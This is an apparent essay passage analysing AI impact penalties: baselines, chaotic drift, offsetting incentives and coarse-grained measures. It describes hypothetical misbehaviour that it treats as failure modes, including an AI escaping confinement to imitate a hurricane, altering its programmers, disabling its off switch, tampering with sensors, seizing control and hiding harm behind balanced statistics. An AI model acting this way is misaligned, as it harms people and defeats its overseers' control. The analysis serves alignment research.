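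All this assumes that doing nothing incurs no penalty. If the designer simulates the timetable city with fresh random numbers or an imperfect model, the gap saturates even when the agent does nothing. The penalty is then about $\beta D$ for every policy, including the idle one, so $\beta$ no longer has an upper limit and the initial penalty for acting no longer deters the agent. Even a very large $\beta$ won't stop the agent from working, and it will restrain only the harms that push the gap above $D$.

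An imperfect simulation also gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause. Suppose that by chance the simulated district has 40 shops after three years and the actual one has 44. The agent didn't cause the difference, but its penalty would be smaller if four shops closed. Krakovna and colleagues found that the inaction baseline prevents interference, but they used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

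### Why better prediction makes it worse

Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for a wide variety of tasks, from atypical ones. Moving around is typical, and firing an onboard weapon is atypical. An agent can still be useful in a sensitive environment if only atypical actions have enormous consequences, because a penalty can rule those out and leave the typical ones available. The penalty becomes a problem when the environment is just as sensitive to typical actions. Holding a bus, for example, is one of the most typical things a dispatcher does, and in the long run it changes the weather as surely as a more drastic action would.

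A dispatcher with a crude world model wouldn't predict this. In its model, the held bus makes up the 40 seconds during the driver's break at the end of the line, the gap closes, and the predicted penalty is small. The same model predicts a large and lasting penalty for shutting down a line, so the penalty works much as the designer intended when the agent plans ahead. If the model is good enough to follow the disturbance through the air and the passengers' lives, both actions lead to saturation. Lindner and colleagues say that agents with something like a powerful physics engine are the most prone to inaction. They don't recommend weakening the agent's predictions, because an agent that can't foresee the consequences of its actions can't avoid harmful ones.

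A crude model doesn't avoid the problem. When the designer computes the penalty from the observed city, the agent is penalized for the saturated gap whether or not it foresaw it. An agent with a crude model can't trace the penalty to anything it did, so it has no reason to behave differently.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how a penalty on side effects could work in testing and fail once the AI's model of the world changes. In training, the AI might have a small causal model in which most actions leave most of the world alone, so it would choose plans with few side effects. Later it might learn that everything it does affects everything in its future. Every action would then carry the maximum penalty, and the AI would behave as if there were no penalty. The article calls one result "chaotic permissiveness". If the AI is going to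 rearrange all the air in the atmosphere anyway, it may as well move the air somewhere useful, even if that means causing a hurricane on purpose. The learned weather models described earlier would make a penalty look sound in testing because they miss most of the early growth of a small disturbance, and a better model would then remove the penalty's effect.

Switching to the stepwise inaction baseline doesn't solve the problem, because in a chaotic city the no-op and the planned action also lead to very different futures, as Lindner and colleagues point out. If the inaction rollout is long enough to show this difference, the agent receives about the same large penalty for every action, whether it holds a bus or blocks an ambulance. It then has a reason to act rarely and to do as much as possible with each action.

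### The vase that goes back on the belt

An agent that has opened a gap can also try to close it. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this with a vase on a conveyor belt. If the vase reaches the end of the belt, it falls off and breaks. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the environment gives no other rewards or penalties. Each episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves plenty of time after the rescue. The desired behaviour is to take the vase off and then stay put.

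Under the inaction baseline, the agent is better off breaking the vase. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. With most of the deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50 and put the vase back on the belt to break. The exceptions were mainly undiscounted measures that count only lost possibilities. Moving the vase off the belt loses none, so the agent has no penalty to undo. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, every measure produced the desired behaviour, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward. The starting-state baseline also did well here, although it had made the agent steal the sushi. All results are averages over 20 random seeds.

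The choice of $\beta$ made no difference to the agents that put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues reported each penalty at the best of their eight weights, and for these agents even the best weight gave the lowest score, so the problem must have appeared at 0.1 as well as at 300. Once the agent had collected its reward of 50, it lost nothing by undoing the rescue, so even a small penalty was enough reason to do it.

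### How long runs make undoing pay

Undoing usually costs something, such as time, fuel or lost reward, and then the length of the run matters. Suppose an effect leaves a standing penalty of $p$ at every step. Over $n$ remaining steps without discounting, it costs the agent $np$. If the run never ends and the agent discounts by $\gamma$, the total is

$$p + \gamma p + \gamma^2 p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-\gamma}.$$

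A standing penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 2 over 20 undiscounted steps. If the agent runs indefinitely, the discounted total is 10 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 with $\gamma = 0.999$. The agent gains by undoing the effect whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than the total penalty.

Take the vase again, and suppose that putting it back costs 30. The agent can rescue the vase and leave it safe, rescue it and put it back, or do nothing. Ignoring the few steps that the actions themselves take, the choices are worth:

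| Length of run | Standing penalty in total | Rescue, leave safe | Rescue, put back | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, no discounting | 2 | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| Endless, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Endless, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 100 | −50 | 20 | 0 |

The vase stays safe in the first two cases and breaks in the third, although the reward, the penalty per step and the loss from undoing are the same. If the agent had no way to put the vase back, it would do nothing in the third case, and the vase would break anyway. A test with 20-step episodes could therefore miss offsetting in an agent that would offset if it ran for longer.

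Over the dispatcher's one-year horizon, a standing penalty of 0.1 a minute adds up to 52,560. Under average reward, the agent would accept a one-off loss of any size to end the standing penalty, because the one-off loss doesn't affect the long-run average and the standing penalty counts in full.

Drift strengthens these incentives further, since the standing penalty grows from 0.1 towards $\beta D$. It also limits what simple undoing can achieve. Putting the vase back doesn't restore the air that the agent stirred up along the way, and it disturbs the air again. An agent with ordinary means can offset its effects only in the parts of the world where a change stays as the agent left it, such as vases, bus routes and totals in official statistics. In an Arbital example of the last kind, an AI cures cancer and then arranges for a corresponding number of people to die of something else, to keep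 the world's annual death figures where they would have been.

### Useful and harmful undoing

The designer wants the agent to undo some of its effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to go to the shop, which requires opening the front door. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door saves the vase, and it counts as offsetting because the agent is undoing its own earlier action.

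Suppose an agent opens a door to leave the house, and a vase will break if the door stays open. The stepwise inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because in the inaction rollout the door stays open and the vase breaks. This penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the baseline includes the broken vase and there is no further penalty for it. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so a broken vase would keep reducing the agent's reward until the end of the run, and the agent closes the door to prevent this. Partly for this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, although their earlier grid-world experiments had favoured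 the stepwise one.

The door and conveyor belt examples differ in whether the effect is the goal of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and the draught is an unwanted side effect. It takes the vase off the belt in order to save it. Lindner and colleagues generalize that undoing is desirable if it concerns states that were merely instrumental to the task, and undesirable if it concerns the consequences of completing it. None of the standard baselines separates the two, since the inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

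For an agent that runs for years, the age of a change also matters. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is acceptable and even welcome, since an action may have a temporary impact that everyone wants removed. Reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. If the dispatcher added a 5:40 bus to the hospital in its first month, withdrawing it a week later would annoy only a few passengers. After three years, nurses have taken jobs and rented flats because of that bus. The timetable city still has no 5:40 bus, so the dispatcher's incentive to withdraw it has not weakened.

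### Paying for the finished state

Krakovna and colleagues suggest letting the agent offset its effects and using the task reward to protect the effects the designer wants. The designer would reward the agent at every step at which the vase is intact, instead of giving a single reward of 50 for the rescue. They argue that saying which effects belong to the task is part of saying what the agent should do, even though nobody can expect the reward to cover everything the agent shouldn't do.

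The idea suits long runs in one respect. Let the reward be $\rho$ per step while the vase is intact, and let the standing penalty be $p$ per step. The agent gives up $\rho$ and saves $p$ at every step after it breaks the vase, so it keeps the vase if $\rho$ is greater than $p$, whatever the length of the run or the discount factor. This doesn't hold for a one-off reward, as the third row of the table shows. With a drifting baseline, the designer has to choose $\rho$ based on the penalty after saturation rather than the small penalty at the start.

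Lindner and colleagues object that finished states can have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue those states despite the harm. Drift makes this worse by increasing the reward needed. They also object that many tasks have no finished state. The dispatcher's task has none, because it earns its reward a little at a time as long as people wait for buses. The operator could instead reward lasting benefits, such as the nurses' 5:40 bus, at every step, but would have to recognize each benefit and add it to the reward before the agent has reason to remove it.

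Their remaining objection is that an agent receiving steady reward from a finished task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. This objection has less force against continuing agents, since they receive steady reward anyway, and it isn't specific to this proposal. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility with the inaction baseline in a grid world where the agent could disable its off switch to reach a goal. Neither measure stopped the agent from disabling the switch when it counted only losses of ability, but the agent left the switch alone when gains were counted as well.

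A designer might exempt the wanted effects from the penalty instead of rewarding them. Lindner and colleagues sketch how this could work for tasks with a definite goal. The designer would use a causal graph, a diagram of which states bring about which others, to find the states that the goal brings about. The designer would then forbid the agent to interfere with those states but leave it free to offset other effects. Arbital describes a difficulty with such exemptions. If someone asks an AI to paint all cars pink, people's surprise at their pink cars is a consequence of the finished task. But if the AI paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, the further spread of the nanomachines is also a consequence. We can tell the two apart because we like one and dislike the other, but impact penalties were meant to work without that information.

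### Holding the world on its do-nothing path

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has objected that anything a powerful enough agent did would set off butterfly effects, which it would have to cancel to make the gap small again. He expected such an agent to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world as close as possible to the path it would have taken without the agent. In his example, an AI answers a yes-or-no question, and the answer makes the person reading it sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then escapes its confinement and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

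Arbital lists related cases. An AI might alter its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. It might also build a weather-control system early on, so that at least its later actions won't disturb the weather again. This second plan suits a continuing agent because the drawback of building the system occurs once, while the benefit recurs at every later step.

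The incentive can be large. In the ambulance example, with $\beta = 2.2$ and $D = 0.8$, the dispatcher is penalized 1.76 a minute for the saturated gap. If it could close the gap completely, it would gain almost as much as the 2 a minute it earns by doing its job.

The incentive also has limits. If the simulation is accurate, doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the agent won't give up more for control than its task reward is worth. Capping that reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, also limits how much the agent will give up for control. The machinery of control is itself a difference between the two worlds, so a sky full of nanomachines should incur a large penalty unless the deviation measure leaves them out. The objection therefore applies to an agent that can gain control easily and keep the means of control out of the penalty.

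Chaos makes control cheaper than one might expect, because a system that amplifies small disturbances also amplifies small corrections. Suppose the gap grows by a factor $c$ at every step, and the agent can measure it with an error of at most $\delta$. At each step the agent pushes the world back by the measured amount, which leaves a gap of at most $\delta$. By the next step this has grown to at most $c\delta$, so with the measurement error included, the agent never has to push by more than

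$$(c+1)\,\delta.$$

The size of the saturated gap doesn't appear in this formula. If the gap doubles at every step and the agent can measure it to within a thousandth of its saturated size, the agent never needs a push larger than three thousandths of that size. If the agent stops measuring, the gap saturates within about ten steps.

The agent doesn't even have to remove the whole measured gap. If it removes a fixed fraction $k$ at each step, and its measurements are exact, the gap follows

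$$e(t+1) = c\,(1-k)\,e(t),$$

and fades away whenever $k$ is greater than $1 - 1/c$. For a gap that doubles at every step, the agent has to remove just over half of it each time. Physicists call this synchronization, since one chaotic system ends up following another. They have synchronized and stabilized chaotic lasers and electronic circuits with small, continual corrections of this kind.

The atmosphere is harder to control than a laser, which has few variables and lets the experimenter reach all the ones that matter. In Selz and Craig's simulations, the early burst multiplied the difference in wind speed by about 300 within 12 hours. An agent that made one correction every 12 hours would therefore have to make each one about 300 times larger than the gap left by the last. To keep that gap to a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's forecasts, the level at which those simulations began,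 it would need observations about a thousand times more accurate than today's. It would also need to act wherever a cloud might grow. The pushes could be tiny, but the agent would need sensors and equipment almost everywhere, which is much of the power Yudkowsky was worried about.

The agent also needs to know the path it is aiming for, and all it has is a simulation of the do-nothing world. If the simulation were perfect, the path would be one that the real atmosphere could have followed, and small corrections would be enough to keep it there. With an imperfect simulation, the agent would have to keep forcing the weather onto a path that it wouldn't naturally take, and the force would grow with the errors in the model. The penalty would reward it all the same, because the penalty compares the actual city with the simulated one. (A designer who copies the observed weather into the simulated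 city uses synchronization in the other direction, which closes the gap without touching the real weather.)

People would be harder to steer than air because they react. A commenter on the online essay *superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a controller with a tight feedback loop can correct for an outside disturbance with much less intelligence than it took to plan the disturbance, unless the disturbance disables the controller. The remark is informal and offered without evidence, but thermostats and bus drivers do work this way. A driver who finds the bus running early waits at the next stop, even if the agent's plan needed the bus to be early. To hold a city on a prescribed path, the agent would have to overpower thousands of such corrections or disable the people who make them.

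No bus dispatcher could do this, and one that could would probably find it easier to tamper with the sensors that report the gap. The realistic danger is that the dispatcher will bring back the old routes and passenger numbers wherever these count for enough in the penalty, even though it can't bring back the timetable city's weather or the babies born there. What it tries to hold in place therefore depends on which features of the city the designer chose to measure.

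## Describing the world coarsely

A designer can coarse-grain the comparison, which means describing the world by chosen summary variables and ignoring finer differences. Suppose the description includes how many babies are born each year but not who they are. If births are independent chance events, the yearly totals in two unrelated histories of a city with about 10,000 births a year would typically differ by about 140, or 1.4%. The dispatcher's city and the timetable city therefore still have similar birth totals after three years, although most of the babies are different people.

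### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the fact that anything an AI does will rearrange particles throughout the future, and that hardly any of this matters. Nobody minds if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been. Under the heading "Twenty billion questions", they propose a description that leaves such things out. The designer builds it in four steps:

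1. Choose millions or even billions of variables, as varied as possible. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.
2. Remove any variable that the AI changes just by running. The AI's own electricity consumption has to go, but the consumption of the whole county can stay if the AI's share disappears in the noise.
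3. For each possible world $w$, write the values of all the variables in a list $V_w$. Continuous variables need bins, so that two almost equal air pressures count as the same value.
4. Treat two worlds $v$ and $w$ as the same if their lists are the same:

$$v \cong w \quad \text{if and only if} \quad V_v = V_w.$$

Worlds whose variables all fall in the same bins form a cell. A thousand variables with ten bins each give $10^{1000}$ possible cells. Armstrong and Levinstein compare how probable each cell is with the AI switched on and with it switched off. They couldn't do this with fully detailed worlds, because each of those either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases.

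The variables can be defined loosely. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but it would do so whether or not the AI was on. Nobody has to measure the variables precisely either, since the AI estimates the penalty from its own model of the world.

A designer who compares two single histories, as with the inaction baseline, can't use the cells as they stand. If two unrelated histories agree on each variable half the time, the chance that they agree on a thousand independent variables is $2^{-1000}$. Drift would put the two cities in different cells almost immediately, and a cell has no way of being nearly right. The designer needs a distance instead. Naiff and Goel supply one by writing the description as a feature vector, $\Phi(s) = (\phi_1(s), \dots, \phi_n(s))$, where each $\phi_i$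 turns a state into a number. One possible deviation measure is then

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \big|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(s'_t)\big|\Big],$$

the expected size of the largest gap on any single feature. For the bus dispatcher, the features might be the average wait on each line, the number of open shops in each district and the time ambulances take to arrive.

### Averages and extremes

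Combining many readings into an average can remove most of the drift. Suppose the temperature at any one place typically varies by 5 degrees around what is normal for the season. After saturation the weather in the two worlds is unrelated, so two readings from the same place differ by about $5\sqrt{2}$, or 7 degrees. If the designer averages 10,000 independent readings in each world, the two averages differ by only about

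$$\frac{7}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.07 \text{ degrees}.$$

An agent that warmed every place by one degree could not be detected from a single thermometer. In the average of the readings, its effect is 14 times the typical difference due to drift. Averaging also makes the weight $\beta$ easier to choose. In the ambulance example, $\beta$ had to lie between $q/h$ and $g/D$, where $D$ is the saturated gap and $h$ is what the harm adds to it. Averaging divides $D$ by 100, which makes the upper limit 100 times higher, but leaves $h$ unchanged if the harm affects every reading equally.

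The calculation depends on the readings being independent, and real ones rarely are. If the differences at any two places have correlation $\rho$, the difference between the averages of $n$ readings is about

$$7\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}},$$

which never falls below $7\sqrt{\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.2 degrees, however many thermometers the designer adds. Ten thousand thermometers in one city are worth little more than one, because they all share the same weather. The dispatcher's figures have the same problem, since a snowfall lengthens the wait on every line on the same morning.

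Averaging also hides local harm. A fire that raises one of 10,000 readings by 700 degrees raises their average by only 0.07 degrees. Averaging $n$ readings divides $D$ by $\sqrt{n}$ at best, but it divides the $h$ of a local harm by $n$, so the range of useful weights for such harms narrows or disappears.

The largest gap, which Naiff and Goel use, would register the fire, but it is much more sensitive to drift. If the differences are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of $n$ is roughly $7\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, or about 30 degrees for 10,000 readings and 45 for a billion. Adding variables therefore makes the saturated gap larger. (Armstrong and Levinstein can recommend billions of variables because their version takes the largest difference between probabilities, not between readings.) The one-degree warming that stood out in the average is almost undetectable in the largest gap.

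A designer could penalize both the average and the largest gap, which would cover the widespread harm and the extreme one. But a moderate harm in one place, such as the loss of three shops in the quiet district, would still add almost nothing to the penalty. If one reading rises by 10 degrees, the average moves by 0.001 and the largest gap probably doesn't change.

### Describing a state by what the agent could still do

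Relative reachability and attainable utility are coarse descriptions too, because they ignore where things are and record only what the agent could still do. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for those steps. If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is undiscounted, and $R$ is just the highest probability with which the agent could ever reach $y$. Relative reachability averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

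$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big).$$

Attainable utility uses $n$ reward functions instead of states. With $V_i(s)$ for the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect from $s$ on, it is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|.$$

Undiscounted reachability makes a large class of drift free. Suppose the agent could certainly get from the actual state $s$ to the baseline state $s'$, and also back again. To reach some third state $x$ from $s$, it could first go to $s'$ and then follow the best route from there, so $R(s;x)$ is at least as large as $R(s';x)$. The same argument in the other direction shows that $R(s';x)$ is at least as large as $R(s;x)$. The two are therefore equal for every $x$, each term in the sum is zero, and so is the penalty. It doesn't matter how long the two worlds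 have been drifting. If the buses have merely ended up in different depots, the agent pays nothing. (Discounted reachability charges something for the time it would take to move them.)

For the same reason, the agent gets no penalty for harm it could reverse. A dispatcher that leaves the quiet district without buses for a year could restore the service any morning, so it isn't penalized as long as the damage stays repairable. It has a reason to keep the repair possible but no reason to carry it out. Naiff and Goel make the related point that a very capable agent has so many actions available that it can do a lot of damage and still be able to achieve whatever it could before.

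Irreversible differences do count, including those that come from drift. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are four states. If vase 1 is broken in the actual world and both are whole in the baseline, the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. If vase 1 is broken in the actual world and vase 2 in the baseline, the penalty is 1/4, although each world has one whole vase. The children of the two cities are like these vases, because the agent can't bring about the particular children who would have been born under the timetable, so each counts as a loss.

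The example extends to any number of things that the agent can destroy but not create. Let $m$ of them exist only in the baseline and $k$ only in the actual world. If the states are all the possible combinations of things that exist or don't, relative reachability comes to

$$d_{RR} = 2^{-k}\,(1 - 2^{-m}).$$

With $m=1$ and $k=0$ this gives the 1/2 from the example, and with $m=k=1$ it gives the 1/4. If the agent now destroys $j$ things that both worlds share, $m$ becomes $m+j$. Once $m$ reaches ten, the agent could destroy everything the worlds still share and raise its penalty by no more than 0.1%. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is larger than for breaking one, but hardly larger than for breaking ten. In a drifting city, ten changed births are enough to make the measure almost insensitive to further destruction.

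This happens because every state has the same weight in the average. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. Attainable utility allows another solution, because the designer can choose the reward functions. With one function per vase, the penalty rises in proportion to the number of vases broken. The designer can also pick functions that ignore identity, such as one that counts how many children finish school instead of checking whether a particular child does. Random reward functions don't provide this protection if they depend on every detail of the state.

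But ignoring identity can hide real losses. Krakovna and colleagues discuss this problem with penalizing a fall in empowerment, a measure of how much control the agent has over future states. Empowerment can stay the same when one state becomes unreachable and a different one becomes reachable, so an agent could exchange a valuable option for a worthless one without penalty. Similarly, a description that treats one set of babies as equivalent to another may also treat two buildings as equivalent, and so hide the loss of the more valuable one.

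A city has too many states to list. For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close. An agent that ends up in state $\tilde{s}$ when the target was $x$ scores $e^{-\delta(\tilde{s},x)}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two. The designer has to supply $\delta$, which means deciding which differences between two states of the city matter.

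### Two recent versions

A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds such an agent's objective from five separate terms in order of priority. Obeying people comes first and the task comes last. Low impact is fourth, with a weight large enough to override the task. Its penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\bar{u}_i(b) - \bar{u}_i(b')\big|.$$

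Here $b$ is the agent's belief about the state if it takes the no-op, and $b'$ is its predicted belief after the action. Each $u_i$ gives the state a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the off switch works, and $\bar{u}_i$ is the expected score under a given belief. Nayebi presents this as an extension of attainable utility, but each $u_i$ scores the state itself, not how well the agent could do from there. In practice it is closer to a feature vector with an average in place of the maximum. Because the formula takes the expectations before the difference, effects that the agent can't predict tend to cancel.

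The baseline in this formula is less suited to a changing world. Nayebi's no-op leaves the state unchanged, so the agent compares its prediction with the state just before it acted. If rush hour was about to begin anyway and one of the $u_i$ depends on traffic, the formula penalizes the agent for the change in traffic. The proofs cover a fixed number of rounds. Nayebi reports that such impact signals work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and leaves agents that run for several hours to future work.

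*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) describes the world as a list of variables. The agent first learns a set of skills, which are short routines such as fetching a tool, and each skill is supposed to change one variable. The penalty is a weighted distance between the starting state and the current state on all the other variables. Each weight accounts for its variable's range, so that variables with large values can't dominate.

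They tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the agent collected resources among plants it could trample. Even when its task reward ignored the plants, the agent with these skills learned to spare them, while agents with skills from the other methods did not. In another world, the agent tracked mud across the floor, and its description of the state included the number of muddy squares but not their positions. That was enough for the test, where only the number mattered. On a real floor, an agent using the same description could not distinguish mud on a white carpet from mud on the doormat.

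The agent's position was on the list too, so the agent learned skills that involved fetching an object and then walking back to its starting point. Offsetting was harmless here. The comparison also restarted with each skill, and no skill lasted more than 40 steps, which left little time for drift.

### Which differences to ignore

Lindner and colleagues object that describing the world with coarse features doesn't make it less chaotic. Local weather is coarse compared with atoms, yet it becomes unrelated in the two worlds within weeks. The air pressure in Dhaka, one of the variables on Armstrong and Levinstein's list, is weather, so it would soon become useless for comparing single histories. The rotation of Io, also on the list, would stay the same in both worlds for longer than any agent is likely to run, but only because almost nothing affects it, including almost any harm an agent could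 do on Earth.

Long averages are a compromise. The yearly rainfall in Dhaka drifts much less than today's air pressure, but a large enough disaster would still change it. But long averages also respond slowly. If the dispatcher makes every passenger wait six minutes longer for a month, the yearly average wait rises by only half a minute, and the agent has the other eleven months to bring it back down.

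Lindner and colleagues also doubt that the designer can keep control of the features. Their example is a program that forecasts demand for an online shop and does better with broad totals than with a separate model of every customer. A more advanced system might switch to different features, at any level of detail, if they improved its predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein's wire partly addresses this problem because it ties the variable to a physical signal rather than to the AI's own concepts, but the AI can then change the variable by interfering with the wire.

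Naiff and Goel have the same worry about learned concepts of impact. They compare it with a person who loses their faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy is serious. One of their suggestions is to train a separate classifier on human judgements of impact after the main model has formed its picture of the world, so that the training doesn't alter that picture. They haven't tested this, and they note that the model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

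Physical size is a poor guide to which differences matter. Naiff and Goel quote a case that Stuart Armstrong described in 2021, in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact means displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison, since all living people together weigh less than a ten-trillionth of what the Earth does. Lindner and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which an AI runs a chemical plant and the penalty depends on the mass of the waste. The AI chooses the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is poisonous and another reaction's slightly heavier waste would be harmless. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it either shuts the plant down or leaves the risk of poison.

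Scaling each variable by its range, as Colaço Carr and colleagues do, would stop the orbits from outweighing everything else. But it would also give the brightness of the South Pole as much weight as the death rate. The designer has to set the weights according to what people care about, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

Naiff and Goel accept this but argue that the job is still easier than writing down human values in full. Proxies are often enough, since people can see that the moon's disappearance would be a large impact without caring about the moon for its own sake. People also agree more about what is big than about what is good. Naiff and Goel say that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where two people do disagree, the designer can be cautious and use the larger of their two measures, $\max(d_A, d_B)$. The drawback for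 a continuing agent is that each additional person can raise the saturated gap but never lower it. Lindner and colleagues are less hopeful, and expect value functions that cover every possible state to contain the same kinds of mistakes as the original reward.

### Compensating on the listed variables

Coarse-graining makes offsetting much easier. No bus dispatcher could restore the whole city to how it would have been if the buses had just followed the timetable. But if the penalty depends on only ten figures, the dispatcher only has to bring those ten back to their baseline values, and it can change everything else without penalty.

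Suppose one of the figures is the average time an ambulance takes to arrive. The dispatcher parks spare buses on the road into the quiet district, which makes ambulances six minutes slower there. If 5% of the city's calls come from that district, the average rises by 0.3 minutes. The dispatcher can cancel this by keeping buses out of the way elsewhere, so that ambulances reach every other call 19 seconds sooner. The average then returns to what it would have been, but people in the quiet district still wait six minutes longer.

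The operator could stop this trick by listing the arrival time for each district separately, which is essentially Armstrong and Levinstein's defence. They expect each additional variable to make it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan, because the plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once. They picture the list as a box in a space with a huge number of dimensions. The AI has to stay inside the box, and the designer hopes everything inside is safe.

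A rough count shows how many variables this takes. Suppose the agent has $m$ independent ways of adjusting the world and the designer lists $n$ variables. The effects of small adjustments add up, and the agent needs the total effect on each variable to be zero. This gives $n$ equations in $m$ unknowns, so at least $m - n$ independent combinations of adjustments don't affect any listed variable. The dispatcher makes 43,200 decisions in a 30-day month. If each decision counts as one adjustment and the operator lists 10,000 monthly figures, at least 33,200 such combinations remain. Most are probably harmless, such as delaying one bus instead of another. To rule them all out, the operator would need at least 43,200 figures that respond to the decisions in different ways. Even then, the dispatcher could hide small effects in the figures' ordinary variation.

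The count also shows where the defence fails, since an agent that acquires more ways of acting on the world increases $m$ while $n$ stays as the designer set it. Armstrong and Levinstein admit in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set all the variables to any values it chose. They say the list is meant to catch the AI before it begins to make sweeping changes, since it would presumably have to disturb some of the variables on the way.

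For a continuing agent, that disturbance may not be enough of a deterrent. Suppose taking control needs a week, during which the gap on the listed variables rises to $M$, and that afterwards the agent holds the gap at zero. If the agent carries on as before, it pays for the saturated gap $D$ at every step. With an expected horizon of one year, the first week makes up about 1.9% of the discounted total, so control reduces the agent's penalties whenever

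$$0.019\,M < D.$$

The plan would become unprofitable only if the week of upheaval disturbed the listed variables more than 50 times as much as ordinary drift does. Under average reward, no week-long disturbance would make it unprofitable, however large.

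## Comparing probabilities instead of single histories

The saturated gap gives the agent its reason to take control. It exists because the designer compares one actual history with one imagined history. The designer could instead compare the probabilities of what might happen in each world. Suppose a hurricane strikes exactly one of 100 places every year, and almost anything the agent does changes which one. If the hurricanes in the actual and imagined worlds are independent, they strike different places with probability 0.99. But in each world, every place has a 0.01 probability of being struck, so the two distributions are identical and a penalty on the difference between them is zero.

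### The order of the calculation

The two penalties use the same ingredients in a different order. A designer who compares histories takes the difference within each pair of histories and then averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(s_t; s'_t)\big].$$

A designer who compares probabilities averages over chance in each world separately, and then measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$D\big(P(s_t),\, P(s'_t)\big).$$

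Stuart Armstrong warned about this in 2012, three years before his paper with Levinstein. An AI may be unable to predict where its actions will send a hurricane, yet be sure that the hurricane will end up somewhere other than where it would have gone if the AI had done nothing. The AI will find a large difference if it estimates the difference between the two worlds directly, but the hurricane cancels out if it first estimates the probability of each outcome in each world and then subtracts.

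With this order, the designer also doesn't have to choose between shared and independent noise. The designer can't determine from records how the outcomes of the action and the no-op are linked, but the no-op's distribution is the same whatever the link. An idle agent therefore receives no penalty, apart from some sampling error, even when the designer simulates the two worlds with different random numbers.

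Lindner and colleagues recommended such a comparison in 2021 and knew of no impact penalty that used it. They write the actual world's distribution as $p(s_t \mid A)$, where $A$ is the sequence of actions the agent took, and average over every disturbance that didn't come from the agent. Conditioning on actions can cause errors if the agent reacts to events. The bus dispatcher sends extra buses when it snows, so its list of actions is evidence of snow, and a designer who conditions on the list will count the snow as a difference from the baseline. If the designer instead replays the list in simulated cities with other weather, the extra buses turn up on sunny days. Comparing policies, which are rules for responding to whatever happens, is safer because the simulated dispatcher can then respond to the simulated weather.

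### Why chaos helps

A common measure of the difference between two distributions is total variation, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a list of outcomes $w$, it is

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_w |P(w) - Q(w)|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

On a dial with a circumference of 1, a pointer moves at every step to twice its clockwise distance from the top, going round again if it passes the top. A forecaster knows only that the pointer starts somewhere in an interval of width 0.01, and the agent nudges it by 0.001. The possible positions with and without the nudge overlap by nine tenths, so the total variation is 0.1. Each step doubles both the nudge and the forecaster's uncertainty, and the total variation stays at 0.1 for eight steps. By then the possible positions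 have spread all the way round the dial. At the ninth step the nudged pointer is almost opposite where it would have been without the nudge, but the total variation has fallen to 0.023, and at the tenth it is 0.002.

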